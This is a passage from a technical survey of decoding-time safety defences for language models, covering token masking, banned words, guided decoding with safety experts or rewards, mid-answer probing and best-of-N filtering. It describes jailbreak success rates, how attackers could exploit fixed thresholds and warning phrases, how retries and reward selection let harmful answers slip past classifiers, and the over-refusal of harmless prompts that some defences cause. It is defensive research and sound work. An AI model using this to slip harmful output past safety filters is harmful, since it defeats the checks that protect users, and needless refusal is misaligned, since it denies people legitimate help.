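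With this penalty, the two models produced practically no loops, even under greedy decoding, and scored as well as before. It slowed generation by 0.55% for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and by 0.03% for one with 32 billion. Ginart and colleagues expect the penalty to do worse when the user wants repetition, such as the letter "a" 100 times.

A refusal that repeats an earlier one is also a repeated passage, so the LZ penalty can make it less likely if the earlier refusal is still in the window. At a single step, the penalty could raise a 0.1% chance of complying to about 1.5% at most, compared with 9% in the example with a factor of 1.3. Experiments by Ginart and colleagues and by Lazaridis and colleagues show that penalties can break code and change the wording of refusals, but neither group measured how the rate of harmful answers varies with penalty strength.

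### Masking tokens that break a rule

A penalty makes tokens less likely, while constrained decoding forbids them. Before each draw, the program finds the tokens that would leave at least one way to finish the text within the rule. It sets the probability of all the others to zero and rescales:

pᵢ′ = aᵢ × pᵢ / Σⱼ aⱼ × pⱼ

where aᵢ is 1 for an allowed token and 0 for a forbidden one. Operators mostly use this masking to produce text for other software to read, such as database queries or JSON, a format that stores data in named fields. Dang and Ermon (2026), in *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata*, describe it as a standard part of the software that runs language models.

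A format mask rescales the remaining probabilities as top-p does, but it can remove much more of the probability at one step. Top-p 0.95 never removes more than 5%, while a mask that allows only one token, with a probability of 0.1%, removes 99.9% and forces the model to output that token.

A format constraint guarantees that every answer follows its rule, provided the program enforces the rule correctly and the text doesn't hit a length limit. This is a stronger guarantee than safety training can give, but it covers only what the rule expresses. For example, a JSON grammar specifies where the brackets and quotation marks go, so instructions for making a weapon can still be valid JSON. Harm mostly depends on what a text means and what someone could do with it, and no existing grammar captures these.

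### Banned words

The simplest rule against harmful output is a list of forbidden words. It stops the model from writing those exact words, but the model can often say the same thing in other words. Suppose the next word in a harmful answer is "bomb" with a probability of 60%, "device" with 30% and "charge" with 10%. Banning "bomb" raises "device" to 75% and "charge" to 25%, and the model continues the harmful answer with one of those words instead.

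Hugging Face's documentation gives a harmless example of this. Alice says that she loves cats and asks Bob what he loves, and the model writes Bob's reply. Without restrictions, the reply is "I love cats". When the program forbids any pair of consecutive tokens from the prompt, the reply becomes "My cats are very cute", which still expresses fondness for cats.

The list also blocks harmless text. With "bomb" on it, a model can't write normally about the Second World War, bath bombs or what to do after a bomb threat. The list even blocks some of the refusals it is meant to encourage, such as "I won't help you build a bomb". A longer list blocks more paraphrases but also more harmless sentences.

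### Checking code as the model writes it

Rules work better when the unwanted property has an exact definition, as some programming errors do. Maghera, Arya and colleagues (2026), in *AGDECODE*, built a system that prevents three such errors in the language C: dividing by zero, using a variable before giving it a value, and following a null pointer (a reference to a memory location that doesn't exist). For each token that the model proposes, the system

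1. parses the unfinished program and marks the missing parts as holes
2. translates the program and the safety rules into logical formulas
3. asks an automatic solver whether there is any way to fill the holes without breaking the rules
4. rejects the token if there isn't.

In one test, the model wrote a function to sort a list, starting with a check that the list exists. The system then allowed the code to read an item from the list. When the researchers removed the check, the system rejected the opening bracket needed to read an item. A list of banned tokens couldn't do this, because whether the bracket is safe depends on the rest of the program.

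The evaluation used CodeLlama-13B, an older open model, on 77 programming tasks at three temperatures. The solver usually rejected unsafe tokens within 2 milliseconds, but the median time to approve a safe one was between 1.1 and 2 seconds. It reached the five-second limit on 21.7% to 25.4% of checks. At a temperature of 0.5, these timeouts alone added up to about 76 minutes. The delay depended more on how many ways the program could continue than on its length, so checking only at the end of each statement would be much faster.

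When the solver ran out of time, the system accepted the token and relied on a later check of the whole program. The code isn't guaranteed to be safe until that check succeeds. The system could instead reject every token it can't verify, which would preserve the guarantee but block some correct programs. Maghera and colleagues use examples to show that the method works, but they don't report how many of the 77 programs were finished and safe.

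Even with a perfect solver, the guarantee would cover only those three errors. The system doesn't model memory fully, so it can't rule out other memory errors. It also has no rule about what a program is for, so a virus without those three errors could pass every check.

### What strict formats cost in quality

Researchers disagree about whether format constraints make answers worse. Maghera and colleagues argue that masking distorts the model's probabilities and may make the output less coherent. A mask checks whether a valid ending exists, but not how likely the model is to write it.

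Suppose the correct answer to a question is 1.5, but the format allows only whole numbers. Without a mask, the model rounds up and writes "2" 10% of the time. The other 90% of the time it starts with "1", and in 99% of those cases it adds a decimal point instead of stopping. Among valid answers, "2" is therefore about 11 times as common as "1". The mask allows "1" as a first token but then blocks the decimal point, so the constrained model answers "1" 90% of the time.

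Maghera and colleagues ran into a similar problem with C code. Once the model had written the symbol for following a pointer, it was usually too late to add the check that would have made this safe, because their system couldn't delete the symbol. The attempt then almost always failed.

Dang and Ermon present contrary evidence. They tested constraints on diffusion language models, which fill in many positions of a text at once instead of writing from left to right. On a test of calling software functions in a fixed format, constraints raised the accuracy of the Dream-7B model from 63.9% to 71.5% with greedy decoding, and from 22.3% to 69.0% with random sampling. Generation took less than 5% longer. They also report gains on Sudoku, database queries and mathematics.

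These results are compatible with the argument about distortion, because Dang and Ermon's method is more than a simple mask. In a diffusion model, tokens that are each acceptable can be wrong together. For example, "1." and ".1" are both valid numbers, but a model that fills both positions independently might write "..". Their method therefore weights complete valid texts by the model's probabilities at every step, which should avoid most mistakes like the one with 1.5. A constraint also has an obvious advantage in tasks such as function calls, where a badly formatted answer fails however good its content is. Strict formats seem to help when the task already requires the format and the model often gets it wrong, and are more likely to hurt when the model's best answer doesn't fit the format.

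### Formats with no place for a refusal

When a format constraint rules out the best answer, that answer is often a refusal. For example, a clinic's app might ask a model for a drug dose in milligrams and accept only digits. For a risky combination of drugs, the model might give a 97% probability to openings such as "I can't recommend a dose" and 3% to digits. The constraint removes every opening that isn't a digit and rescales the 3% to 100%, so the app always gets a number.

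This follows from the definition of masking, so it holds for any model. More safety training might raise the probability of refusing from 97% to 99.99%, but the mask would still set it to zero. Training can change only which number the model outputs. Greedy decoding doesn't help either, because the mask has removed the most likely token.

If a less strict format includes a free-text field, the model can decline there. But the format still blocks the usual first words of a refusal. If safety training mostly shapes the first few tokens, the model may be less likely to refuse once it has started filling in a form.

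The remedy is a separate refusal signal, which some commercial interfaces provide. The clinic could allow two kinds of output, one with a dose and one with a refusal. But if the model has had few examples of the refusal form, it might produce it only 20% of the time, even though it would have refused 97% of the time in ordinary text. It would need instructions or training on when to use the form. The app could also let the model begin in ordinary text and apply the format only if the first few tokens don't look like a refusal, much as refusal-gated decoding does.

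The app also has to accept a refusal as a valid result and, for example, refer the patient to a pharmacist. If it treats the refusal as an error and retries automatically, a model that refuses 97% of the time has a 95% chance of giving a number within 100 attempts.

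## Guided decoding with a safety model or reward

In guided decoding, a second model, a reward, or a classifier estimates how safe the text is while the main model writes it. The program uses this estimate to shift token probabilities or stop the answer. Unlike format constraints, which can't distinguish harmful text from harmless text, the estimate can take meaning into account. It can also be wrong, and many of its errors lead to refusals of harmless requests.

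### Early methods against toxic text

Researchers first used guided decoding to keep models such as GPT-2, which had no safety training, from writing insults and slurs. *GeDi* (2020) uses a small language model that can write in a toxic or a non-toxic style. Comparing the text's probability in each style gives, by Bayes' rule, the chance that it is non-toxic, and the method favours next tokens that keep this chance high. *DExperts* (2021) uses one small model trained on non-toxic text and another trained on toxic text, and adds the difference between their scores to the main model's score:

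uᵢ′ = uᵢ + α × (uᵢ⁺ − uᵢ⁻)

When α = 2 and the non-toxic model scores a token one point higher than the toxic model does, the token's score rises by two points, which multiplies its odds by about 7.4.

Both methods reduced toxicity, but *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) found that GeDi and similar methods made models worse at handling African American English and text that mentions minority groups. The paper traced this to the methods' training data, where names of minority groups often appear in comments labelled toxic. A guide trained on those comments may suppress the names even in harmless sentences.

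Later researchers tried to break this link. *ToxiGen* (2022) supplies about 274,000 machine-written statements about 13 minority groups, some toxic and some harmless, so that a classifier trained on them can't rely on a group's name alone. XSTest tests for mistaken refusals and includes 250 harmless prompts that sound harmful, such as a request for a murder plot for a novel. Newer methods are usually tested for usefulness on benchmarks such as Just-Eval (general instructions) and GSM8K (school mathematics), which weren't designed to detect whether a model gets worse at handling a dialect.

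### Mixing in a safety-tuned copy

Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *SafeDecoding*, started from the observation that even when a model is about to comply with a harmful request, openings such as "Sorry" are still among its more likely tokens. Their method makes these openings more likely with the help of a second copy of the model, the expert, which they train to refuse more reliably. The training data consists of the model's own refusals of 36 harmful requests. For each new prompt, SafeDecoding then works as follows:

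1. Both models compute probabilities for the next token.
2. The program goes down the two ranked lists of tokens until they have at least five tokens in common, and keeps only the shared tokens.
3. It gives each shared token the weight p + α × (p′ − p), where p is the original model's probability, p′ is the expert's and α is 3.
4. It rescales the weights to add up to 1 and picks a token.
5. After two tokens, the original model continues alone.

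The program stops after two tokens because guiding the whole answer would take longer and could make the model too cautious with harmless requests.

At α = 1, the weight is the expert's probability. A higher α exaggerates the difference between the models. The table gives an invented example with three possible openings, where "Sure" leads to compliance and the other two lead to refusals. The last two columns are for Immune, which uses a safety reward.

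| Opening | Original model | Expert | SafeDecoding, α = 3 | Safety reward | Immune, w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | 60% | 45% | 15% | −1 | 17% |
| I | 25% | 35% | 55% | +1 | 52% |
| Sorry | 15% | 20% | 30% | +1 | 31% |

For "Sure", the SafeDecoding weight is 0.60 + 3 × (0.45 − 0.60) = 0.15. Greedy decoding would choose "Sure" from either model alone but chooses "I" from the mixture.

SafeDecoding also exaggerates the expert's mistakes. Suppose the original model would answer a harmless question 99% of the time and the expert 80%. If the only possible openings are answering and refusing, the weight for answering is 0.99 + 3 × (0.80 − 0.99) = 0.42, so SafeDecoding with greedy decoding refuses a question that either model alone would have answered.

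The way the program rescales token weights into probabilities affects how often rare harmful outputs appear. A token that the expert makes much less likely can get a negative weight, which can't be a probability. Xu and colleagues mostly used greedy decoding, where only the ranking matters. Wang, Zhu and Cheng (2025), in *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding*, mention softmax as one way to rescale, but softmax would be dangerous with random sampling. If five tokens have weights of 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0, softmax gives the first about 40% and each of the others about 15%. A compliant opening that had almost no probability under either model could then appear in 15% of answers. Setting negative weights to zero and dividing by the sum avoids this. Xu and colleagues found that with top-p sampling, the method became slightly less effective as p increased.

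### Adding a safety reward to each token

Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Immune*, replaced the expert with a reward model, a network that scores text for safety. They designed the method for models that read images as well as text. As *MTMCS-Bench* (2026) describes it, the program takes the most likely next tokens and gives each one the score

g(z) = log p(z) + w × Q(z)

where p(z) is the token's original probability and Q(z) is the average safety reward that the finished answer would receive if z came next. The number w sets how much safety counts. (The original formula writes it as 1/α, so a smaller α gives more protection there, the reverse of α in SafeDecoding.) Applying softmax to these scores gives the new probabilities. The program repeats this at every token of the answer.

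In the example, "Sure" has a log-probability of −0.51 and a reward of −1, for a score of −1.51. "I" scores −1.39 + 1 = −0.39, and "Sorry" scores −1.90 + 1 = −0.90. After softmax, the probability of "Sure" is 17%. Doubling w to 2 would lower it to about 3%.

Adding w × Q to a token's log-probability multiplies the token's weight by exp(w × Q). If Q is 2 higher for refusing than for complying and w = 1, the odds of compliance fall by a factor of 7.4, however likely the model was to comply. A 0.1% chance of complying falls to 0.014%, and a 60% chance falls to 17%. Lowering the temperature would instead raise the 60% chance. But a 99% chance falls only to 93% at that step, and if the reward model wrongly prefers the harmful opening, the same factor makes harm more likely. The reward also can't help at a step where all the candidate tokens lead to harm. Much safety training also aims for a high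 reward without moving too far from the original model.

Ghosal and colleagues report that Immune reduced the success rate of text-based jailbreaks of LLaVA-1.6 by 57.82% (apparently percentage points). On average across their tests, the success rate fell from 52.6% to 11.5%, while the score on a test of image understanding went from 34.07 to 33.75. Results for single categories were less consistent, and on one set of image prompts about economic harm, the rate for MiniGPT-4-13B rose from 16.2% to 22.1%. Answers took 14% to 139% longer, depending on the model.

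A guide can also make refusals less likely when they aren't needed. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Aware Contrastive Decoding for Contextual Safety in Multimodal Large Language Models*, tested questions whose safety depends on a picture, such as how to practise a golf swing in an office. Qwen2.5-VL-7B handled only 7.33% of the unsafe cases in ordinary chat correctly. It scored the same with blank images, so its answers mostly didn't depend on the picture. Their method, SafeCoDe, first subtracts the scores the model would give with a blurred-out, noisy version of the picture, which strengthens tokens that depend on what the picture shows. This step alone raised the figure to just 9.51%, so SafeCoDe also uses a separate judge model to label the situation safe or unsafe. For roughly the first five tokens, it raises the scores of refusal tokens if the verdict is unsafe and lowers them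 if it is safe. SafeCoDe therefore depends on the judge being right, because a wrong "safe" verdict suppresses a refusal the model might have given.

### Checking the answer while the model writes it

Instead of changing probabilities, a program can let the model write normally and stop it when the text becomes harmful. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing*, noticed that models sometimes finish a harmful answer with a warning that its contents are illegal. Their method tests how likely such a warning would be at earlier points:

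1. The program picks a random 20% of the steps in the answer as checkpoints.
2. At each checkpoint, it temporarily adds the words "Note that this is" to the text so far.
3. It computes how likely a lightly retrained copy of the model would be to continue with "illegal and unethical".
4. If the continuation is likely enough, the program stops the answer and returns a fixed refusal. Otherwise it removes the added words and the original model continues.

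The score is the average negative log-probability of the n tokens in the continuation:

L = −(1/n) × Σ log P(dᵢ | text so far, earlier dⱼ)

A low L means the warning fits. The threshold is 2.0, which corresponds to a typical token probability of about 13.5%. If the continuation has three tokens with probabilities of 50%, 90% and 40%, L is 0.57, so the answer stops. After part of a cake recipe, the probabilities might be 0.01%, 90% and 1%. L is then 4.6, so the recipe continues.

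The timing of the check matters. In one harmful answer about identity theft, L was 4.37 after the introduction, 0.16 after the first harmful instruction and 5.29 after a closing paragraph about protecting people from the crime. A check only at the end would have let the whole answer through. On one set of altered prompts, checking only the finished answer raised the share of safe results for Qwen2.5-7B from 26.7% to 28.8%, while checking 5% of the steps raised it to 93.1%. This result doesn't apply to filters that read whole answers with a separate classifier, because they work differently.

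The threshold depends on the exact wording. On the same type of harmful answers, the average L was 0.58 for "illegal and unethical" but 4.39 for "not allowed and harmful". A threshold of 2.0 would have missed nearly all of these answers with the second wording.

Frequent checks can also create false alarms. If each check had an independent 0.1% chance of wrongly stopping a harmless answer, 40 checks would stop a 200-token answer 4% of the time, and 400 checks would stop a 2,000-token answer 33% of the time. *TrajGuard* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses two safeguards against this. Its program measures whether the model's internal activity is closer to that typical of harmful requests or of harmless ones. It averages this measure over recent tokens to get a risk score, and pauses the answer only after three high scores in a row. The model then checks whether the partial answer is harmful.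 If it finds the answer safe, the program resets the risk score and the answer continues. The paper reports that TrajGuard stopped an average of 95% of attempts across 12 types of attack, with false alarms below 1.5% and a delay of 5.2 milliseconds per token.

Stopping an answer doesn't erase what the user has already seen. If an app displays each token immediately and the program checks a random 5% of steps, about 20 tokens pass between checks on average. Holding back the latest tokens until the next check would keep users from seeing unchecked text, but it would make the app feel slower.

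### A small safe model that also saves time

Training a safe copy of a large model is expensive, and running it alongside the original takes extra computation. Wang and colleagues instead train a small model, TinyLlama-1.1B, and use it to guide models of 7 and 13 billion parameters. A model that has begun a harmful answer tends to continue it, so they train the small model to refuse even after a harmful start.

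The method builds on speculative sampling, a common way to speed up language models. A small model proposes several tokens, and the large model checks them all at once, which is faster than writing them one by one. Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding adds guidance to this process:

1. The small model proposes three tokens.
2. The large model computes its own probabilities at all three positions in parallel.
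3. At each position, the program mixes the two models' probabilities with the SafeDecoding formula and picks a token from the mixture. If the choice matches the proposal, it moves to the next position. If not, it keeps the new token and discards the remaining proposals.
4. After every seven tokens, it computes the match ratio, the share of those tokens that the small model proposed and the mixture accepted.
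5. A high match ratio selects a mode that favours usefulness, and a low one selects a mode that favours safety.

Agreement between the two models suggests that the request is harmless, since both would answer it. With the initial threshold of 60%, decoding uses the usefulness mode after five matches in seven tokens (71%) and the safety mode after three (43%). (The pseudocode in the paper's appendix mistakenly swaps the two modes.) The threshold falls while the mode stays the same, because the models tend to agree more as an answer gets longer.

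In the usefulness mode, the program considers only tokens that both models rank highly, and α is 0.3 for the Llama 2 models. If the small model's list contains none of the large model's top choices, the program uses the large model's list, which keeps the weaker model from blocking a good answer. In the safety mode, the program considers any token that either model ranks highly, and α rises to 0.8.

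Suppose the large model assigns a probability of 95% to a compliant opening and 0.01% to a refusal, while the small model assigns them 2% and 90%. The usefulness mode could exclude the refusal because it might not be on the large model's list. The safety mode includes it as a candidate, with a weight of 0.0001 + 0.8 × (0.90 − 0.0001) = 0.72. The compliant opening has a weight of 0.21, so greedy decoding selects the refusal.

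Wang and colleagues report that the method reduced the time per token by 8% for Vicuna-7B, 11% for Llama2-7B and 29% for Llama2-13B. It saved the most time where the large model was slowest compared with its helper. Of these three models, Llama2-13B also lost the most mathematical ability, with its GSM8K score falling from 32.3% to 26.5%. The score of the newer Llama-3.1-8B, guided by a one-billion-parameter model, fell from 81.8% to 75.2%.

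### Comparing the results

The results in the table come from tests by each method's developers, except for SafeDecoding's false refusals, which Wang and colleagues measured. "Altered prompts" are harmful requests reworded to get around safety training. The false refusals come from XSTest.

| Method and model | Harm test | Harm before and after | Usefulness before and after | Harmless prompts refused | Change in time |
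|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDecoding, Vicuna-7B | Six sets of altered prompts | 83% → 4% | MT-Bench 6.70 → 6.63 | no figure | +7% |
| SafeDecoding, Llama2-7B | Six sets of altered prompts | 10% → 0.7% | MT-Bench 6.38 → 6.07 | 20.0% → 28.4% | +3% |
| Immune, several models | Altered prompts with images | 52.6% → 11.5% | MM-Vet 34.07 → 33.75 | no figure | +14% to +139% |
| In-decoding probing, Qwen2.5-7B | Seven sets of altered prompts | 69.0% → 4.9% | Just-Eval 4.64 → 4.63 | 7.2% after | +48% |
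| In-decoding probing, Mistral-7B | Seven sets of altered prompts | 87.7% → 1.8% | Just-Eval 4.38 → 4.33 | 4.4% after | no figure |
| Speculative, Llama2-7B | Answers with a harmful start | 34.2% → 5.8% | GSM8K 15.9% → 13.7% | 20.0% → 20.8% | −11% |
| Speculative, Llama2-13B | Answers with a harmful start | 32.4% → 5.5% | GSM8K 32.3% → 26.5% | no figure | −29% |
| Speculative, Vicuna-7B | Answers with a harmful start | 68.8% → 10.3% | GSM8K 24.6% → 22.4% | no figure | −8% |

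Readers can't use these rows to rank the methods because the prompts, models and judges all differ. The usefulness scores also differ. MT-Bench goes up to 10, Just-Eval goes up to 5, and MM-Vet measures image understanding. The probing rows don't include a refusal rate without the defence, so they don't show how many refusals it added. Probing at 5% of steps instead of 20% would add only 12% to the response time and still stop most of the harmful answers.

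SafeDecoding's results were much weaker when other researchers tested it. On the seven sets of altered prompts used by Zhao and colleagues, it lowered the average harm rate only from 69.0% to 67.3% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 87.7% to 80.7% for Mistral-7B. Zhao and colleagues had to train new experts for these models, and those experts may have been less effective, although they were trained with the original scripts. Wang and colleagues found that SafeDecoding made almost no difference when answers began with 20 tokens of harmful text. Guiding two tokens seems to work when those tokens determine whether the model refuses, but to do little when the harm comes later or the expert complies with the request.

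Which method works better can also depend on the test. Speculative decoding was much better than SafeDecoding at stopping answers with a harmful start. But on three sets of altered prompts for Vicuna-7B, its harm rates were 8% to 18%, compared with 0% to 4% for SafeDecoding. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because TinyLlama's conversational style differs too much from Vicuna's.

Measured rates of harm and refusal also depend on how researchers identify refusals. The SafeDecoding tests calculated the harm rate by counting any answer with a stock refusal phrase as safe. Xu and colleagues report that 31 of 250 answers first refused and then complied, which this keyword matching would miss. Keyword matching can also count an answer as harmful when the model goes off topic without refusing. They therefore also had GPT-4 score the answers for harm, and SafeDecoding substantially lowered those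 scores for Vicuna. On harmless prompts, keyword matching can overcount refusals. Wang and colleagues found that SafeDecoding's false refusal rate for Llama2-7B was 65.6% by keyword matching but 28.4% when a language model judged the answers. Many of the extra cases were probably helpful answers that contained a cautious phrase.

### The cost in harmless requests

A model can easily reach a harm rate near zero by refusing almost everything. Howard and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B with SafeDecoding at T = 2.0 and measured both the share of harmful prompts it refused and the share of harmless prompts it answered (see table).

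| Test set | Harmful refused, ordinary | Harmful refused, SafeDecoding | Harmless answered, ordinary | Harmless answered, SafeDecoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | 86.3% | 99.7% | 88.1% | 33.9% |
| XSTest | 91.3% | 98.1% | 88.5% | 56.2% |
| WildJailbreak | 71.9% | 93.4% | 93.0% | 70.9% |

On JailbreakBench, the model refused about 13 more of every 100 harmful prompts with SafeDecoding, but answered 54 fewer of every 100 harmless ones. With refusal-gated decoding, which keeps only the refusals the model would give under greedy decoding, it answered 86.4% of the harmless prompts and refused 92.3% of the harmful ones.

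These harmless prompts are harder than ordinary traffic because JailbreakBench pairs each one with a harmful prompt that a cautious expert could easily confuse it with. Howard and colleagues also had to use an expert made for Llama 3, the predecessor of the model they tested, and a better-matched one might have made fewer mistakes. But Wang and colleagues also found more false refusals on Llama2-7B. The result also explains how SafeDecoding can do well on MT-Bench, where few tasks sound dangerous, and still refuse many harmless questions about sensitive topics.

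Refusing more often can make a method look faster. On the JailbreakBench prompts that the model had answered under greedy decoding, SafeDecoding's median response took about 30% as long as ordinary sampling, because most of the responses were short refusals. Across all three test sets, SafeDecoding took 4% longer than ordinary sampling.

### What the tests leave uncertain

Most of these experiments used open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, many of them several years old. A larger model may need less protection, or may be harder for a small model to guide without losing quality. Wang and colleagues didn't have enough computing power to test their method on a 70-billion-parameter model. These methods need access to token probabilities, and sometimes to the model's internal activity, so only the company that runs a closed model can use most of them on it.

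Most of the test prompts come from public collections, and the altered ones either predate the defence or weren't designed to defeat it. An attacker who knows that a defence uses a fixed warning phrase, a threshold or a limit of two guided tokens could look for weaknesses in it. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested Immune against such an attacker. Xu and colleagues expect attempts to get around SafeDecoding and suggest randomly varying α and the number of guided tokens. This would make the method less predictable but wouldn't correct an expert model that complies with a harmful request.

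An average safety rate can hide large differences between sets of prompts. With in-decoding probing, Llama-3.1-8B gave safe results on 96% to 99% of the altered prompts in each of three sets, but on only 75% of those in a fourth. GLM-4, a model with 9 billion parameters, gave safe results on 61% of the fourth set.

The tests also provide little evidence about rare harm on prompts that the model already refuses most of the time. In-decoding probing stopped every harmful answer on one set of 520 altered prompts, but at 95% confidence that result is compatible with a harm rate as high as almost 0.6%, or nearly 6,000 harmful answers in a million such requests. The main tests of SafeDecoding and the speculative method used greedy decoding, so they don't show how often random sampling would produce a harmful answer to a prompt that got a safe one in the test.

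Sampling each prompt repeatedly, with and without guidance, would more directly measure how guidance affects rare harmful outputs. Importance sampling could reduce the number of samples needed for SafeDecoding and Immune, since both can calculate the probability of a harmful answer under the guided model token by token.

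## Drawing several answers and filtering them

Guided decoding changes an answer while the model generates it, which usually requires access to token probabilities. An operator without that access can let the model finish, run a safety classifier on the answer, and draw another if the classifier rejects it. Some systems instead draw a batch of answers, discard the rejected ones, and return the one that a reward model scores highest. Filtering reduces how often harmful answers are returned, but choosing by reward can cancel that reduction.

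### Harm that passes the filter

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to some prompt with probability h = 0.001. The classifier wrongly accepts a share m = 5% of harmful answers and wrongly rejects a share f = 2% of harmless ones. The harmful share of the accepted answers is

h × m / [h × m + (1 − h) × (1 − f)] = 0.00005 / 0.97907

or about one in 20,000. Whatever h is, the filter multiplies the odds of harm by m / (1 − f), which is about 1/20 here. On a weak prompt with h = 60%, about 7% of the accepted answers are still harmful.

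A classifier that rejects almost everything isn't necessarily a better filter. In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) tested two cost models, which score how harmful an answer is, on 1,000 labelled answers. The older model, from Safe-RLHF, rejected all 534 harmful answers but also 422 of the 466 safe ones. The newer one missed 8 harmful answers and rejected 22 safe ones, so filtering with it divides the odds that an answer is harmful by about 64. Although the older model missed none of the 534 harmful answers, its true miss rate could be as high as 0.56%, at 95% confidence. Because it accepts only 9.4% of safe answers, it might divide the odds by as little as 17. It also needs about 11 draws to get one safe answer accepted.

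The operator must also decide what happens after a rejection. In the first example, a fixed refusal replaces 2% of harmless answers, and allowing a second draw cuts that to 0.04%. On the prompt with h = 0.001, the extra draw barely changes the risk. But if the model answers a prompt harmfully every time, a fixed refusal after the first rejection limits harm to 5% of queries. Allowing up to ten draws raises this to 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%, and with unlimited draws a harmful answer always gets through. (This assumes that the classifier's mistakes are independent. If it always misses the harmful answers to one such prompt in 20 and never misses the others, retrying doesn't change the risk.) A service that retries should therefore stop after a few attempts and refuse.

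### Best-of-N and safety hacking

Best-of-N draws N answers and returns the one with the highest reward. The constrained version first removes any answers that a safety filter rejects, and returns nothing if none are left. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) defines safety hacking as selecting an answer that passes the learned filter but violates the true safety standard.

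The problem can be divided into two parts. Contamination is the harmful share of the accepted answers, which is one in 20,000 in the first example. Amplification is the further increase in harm when the reward model scores the harmful answers higher than the harmless ones.

For any reward score t, let a be the chance that a single draw is harmless, passes the filter and scores above t. Let b be the same chance for a harmful draw. Best-of-N returns a harmful answer whenever at least one harmful accepted draw scores above t and no harmless one does, so the chance of safety hacking is at least

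(1 − a)^N − (1 − a − b)^N

In the worked case from Wachi and colleagues, no harmless answer scores above a certain level, so a = 0, and each draw has a 1% chance of being an accepted harmful answer that scores above it. The formula becomes 1 − 0.99^N, which is 63% for N = 100 and 99% for N = 500.

More generally, the probability of safety hacking approaches 1 as N grows if there are thresholds, which may rise with N, for which N × a approaches zero and N × b grows without limit. This requires harmful answers to become far more common than harmless ones at the very top of the reward scale. That can happen even if the filter and the reward model are both very accurate on average, because selecting from many draws favors the rare answers on which they are wrong.

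The table applies this to the filter from the first example, where each draw has a 0.005% chance of being harmful and accepted.

| Draws | Reward always prefers harmful answers | Reward unrelated to harm | Reward always prefers harmless answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005% | 0.005% | 0.005% |
| 20 | 0.1% | 0.005% | practically 0 |
| 100 | 0.5% | 0.005% | practically 0 |
| 1,000 | 4.9% | 0.005% | practically 0 |

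In the worst case, drawing 20 answers brings the risk back up to 0.1%, the model's risk without a filter, and drawing 100 raises it to 0.5%.

A harmful answer can get the highest score even when harmful answers score lower on average. In a simulation by Wachi and colleagues, 39% of draws were harmless and accepted, 1% were harmful and accepted, and the filter rejected the rest. The harmless answers had a true value of 0.8 and the harmful ones 0.2. The reward model's errors had a standard deviation of 0.2 for harmless answers and 1.0 for harmful ones, so a few harmful answers got extremely high scores. The harmful share of the returned answers rose from 2.3% with one draw to 99.96% with 8,192. When the standard deviation was 0.2 for both groups, the harmful share fell to zero by 32 draws.

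### The effect in a real model

Wachi and colleagues tested this on the language model Qwen2.5-7B, drawing 256 answers to each of 714 harmful requests at T = 1 and top-p 0.95. They filtered the answers with Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, and ranked the rest with a reward model called Beaver. They used a separate classifier from the HarmBench test set to determine which answers were harmful.

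The share of returned answers that were harmful rose from 9.1% with one draw to 13.4% with 256. With 256 draws, every accepted answer was harmful in only 1.6% of cases. In another 11.7%, a harmless answer was available but a harmful one had a higher reward. As the number of draws increased, the average reward rose, but GPT-5 mini, which scored the answers for both safety and usefulness, gave them lower scores.

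The researchers then replaced Beaver with another reward model, Skywork, and kept the same answers, filter decisions and harm labels. The harmful share fell from 9.1% to 6.8% as N grew, which is strong evidence that Beaver's ranking caused the earlier rise. With Beaver and a different filter, ShieldGemma, the share rose less, from 12.1% to 14.8%. The standard errors were 1.0 and 1.3 points, so chance may explain part of that rise.

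The effect was also far from the theoretical worst case. Drawing 256 times as many answers raised harm by about half, probably in part because the harmful answers were concentrated on certain prompts. The HarmBench classifier may have mislabelled some answers as harmful, and Wachi and colleagues don't treat its labels as ground truth. About one accepted answer in 11 was labelled harmful, so the experiment provides little evidence about reward scores for harmful answers that appear once in 20,000.

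### Limiting the influence of the reward

Wachi and colleagues propose a remedy called constrained pessimistic sampling. Instead of always returning the top answer, the program picks one at random from the accepted answers, with weights

weight = max(0, (r − λ) / β)

where r is the reward after the program has clipped it to a fixed range, and β controls how much the reward matters. The program chooses λ so that the weights average 1. No weight can exceed 1 + R/β, where R is the width of the range, so one extreme score can't dominate however large N is.

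If κ is the contamination, they prove that the chance of returning a harmful answer is at most

κ + √[(R/β) × κ × (1 − κ)]

This guarantee is weak for rare harm. With κ at one in 20,000 and the simulation's settings of R = 4 and β = 1, it allows a harm rate of up to 1.4%. The cap on the weights gives a much tighter limit of about 0.025%, because no answer can become more than five times as likely as under a random choice.

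In the simulation, the method kept the share of harmful answers between 1.5% and 2.4% for every N. With β = 0.02, which gives the reward much more weight, the share reached 15% at N = 8,192. The method can't remove harmful answers that the filter has accepted, and it isn't always safer than best-of-N. In the language-model test with the Skywork reward, it returned harmful answers 8.7% of the time, compared with 6.8% for best-of-N, because it relied less on a reward that happened to favour harmless answers.

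### Guarantees about a cost score

Pandit and colleagues offer a guarantee for best-of-N itself. Their program gives each candidate the score

reward − λ × max(0, cost − d)

where d is the highest acceptable cost. If rewards lie between 0 and R_max and λ is at least R_max / ε, the winner's cost is at most d + ε, provided that at least one candidate has a cost of d or less. The reason is simple: a candidate above the limit would have a negative score and lose to the acceptable one. The guarantee is about the cost model's number, so a harmful answer with a low cost can still win.

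In one paper's human check on 80 prompts, choosing from ten answers gave safe results on 76 prompts (95%) for a model trained with the paper's method and 49 (61%) for one trained with Safe-RLHF. Most of this gap probably comes from the training, because the rates were similar in a separate test with one answer per prompt. In that test, people judged 93.6% of the first model's answers safe and 64.0% of the Safe-RLHF model's.

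InferenceGuard makes a stronger claim. Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, designed it to produce safe answers with a probability approaching one. The program gives each answer a safety budget and subtracts a cost whenever the text becomes more harmful. It then searches for a good answer that stays within the budget:

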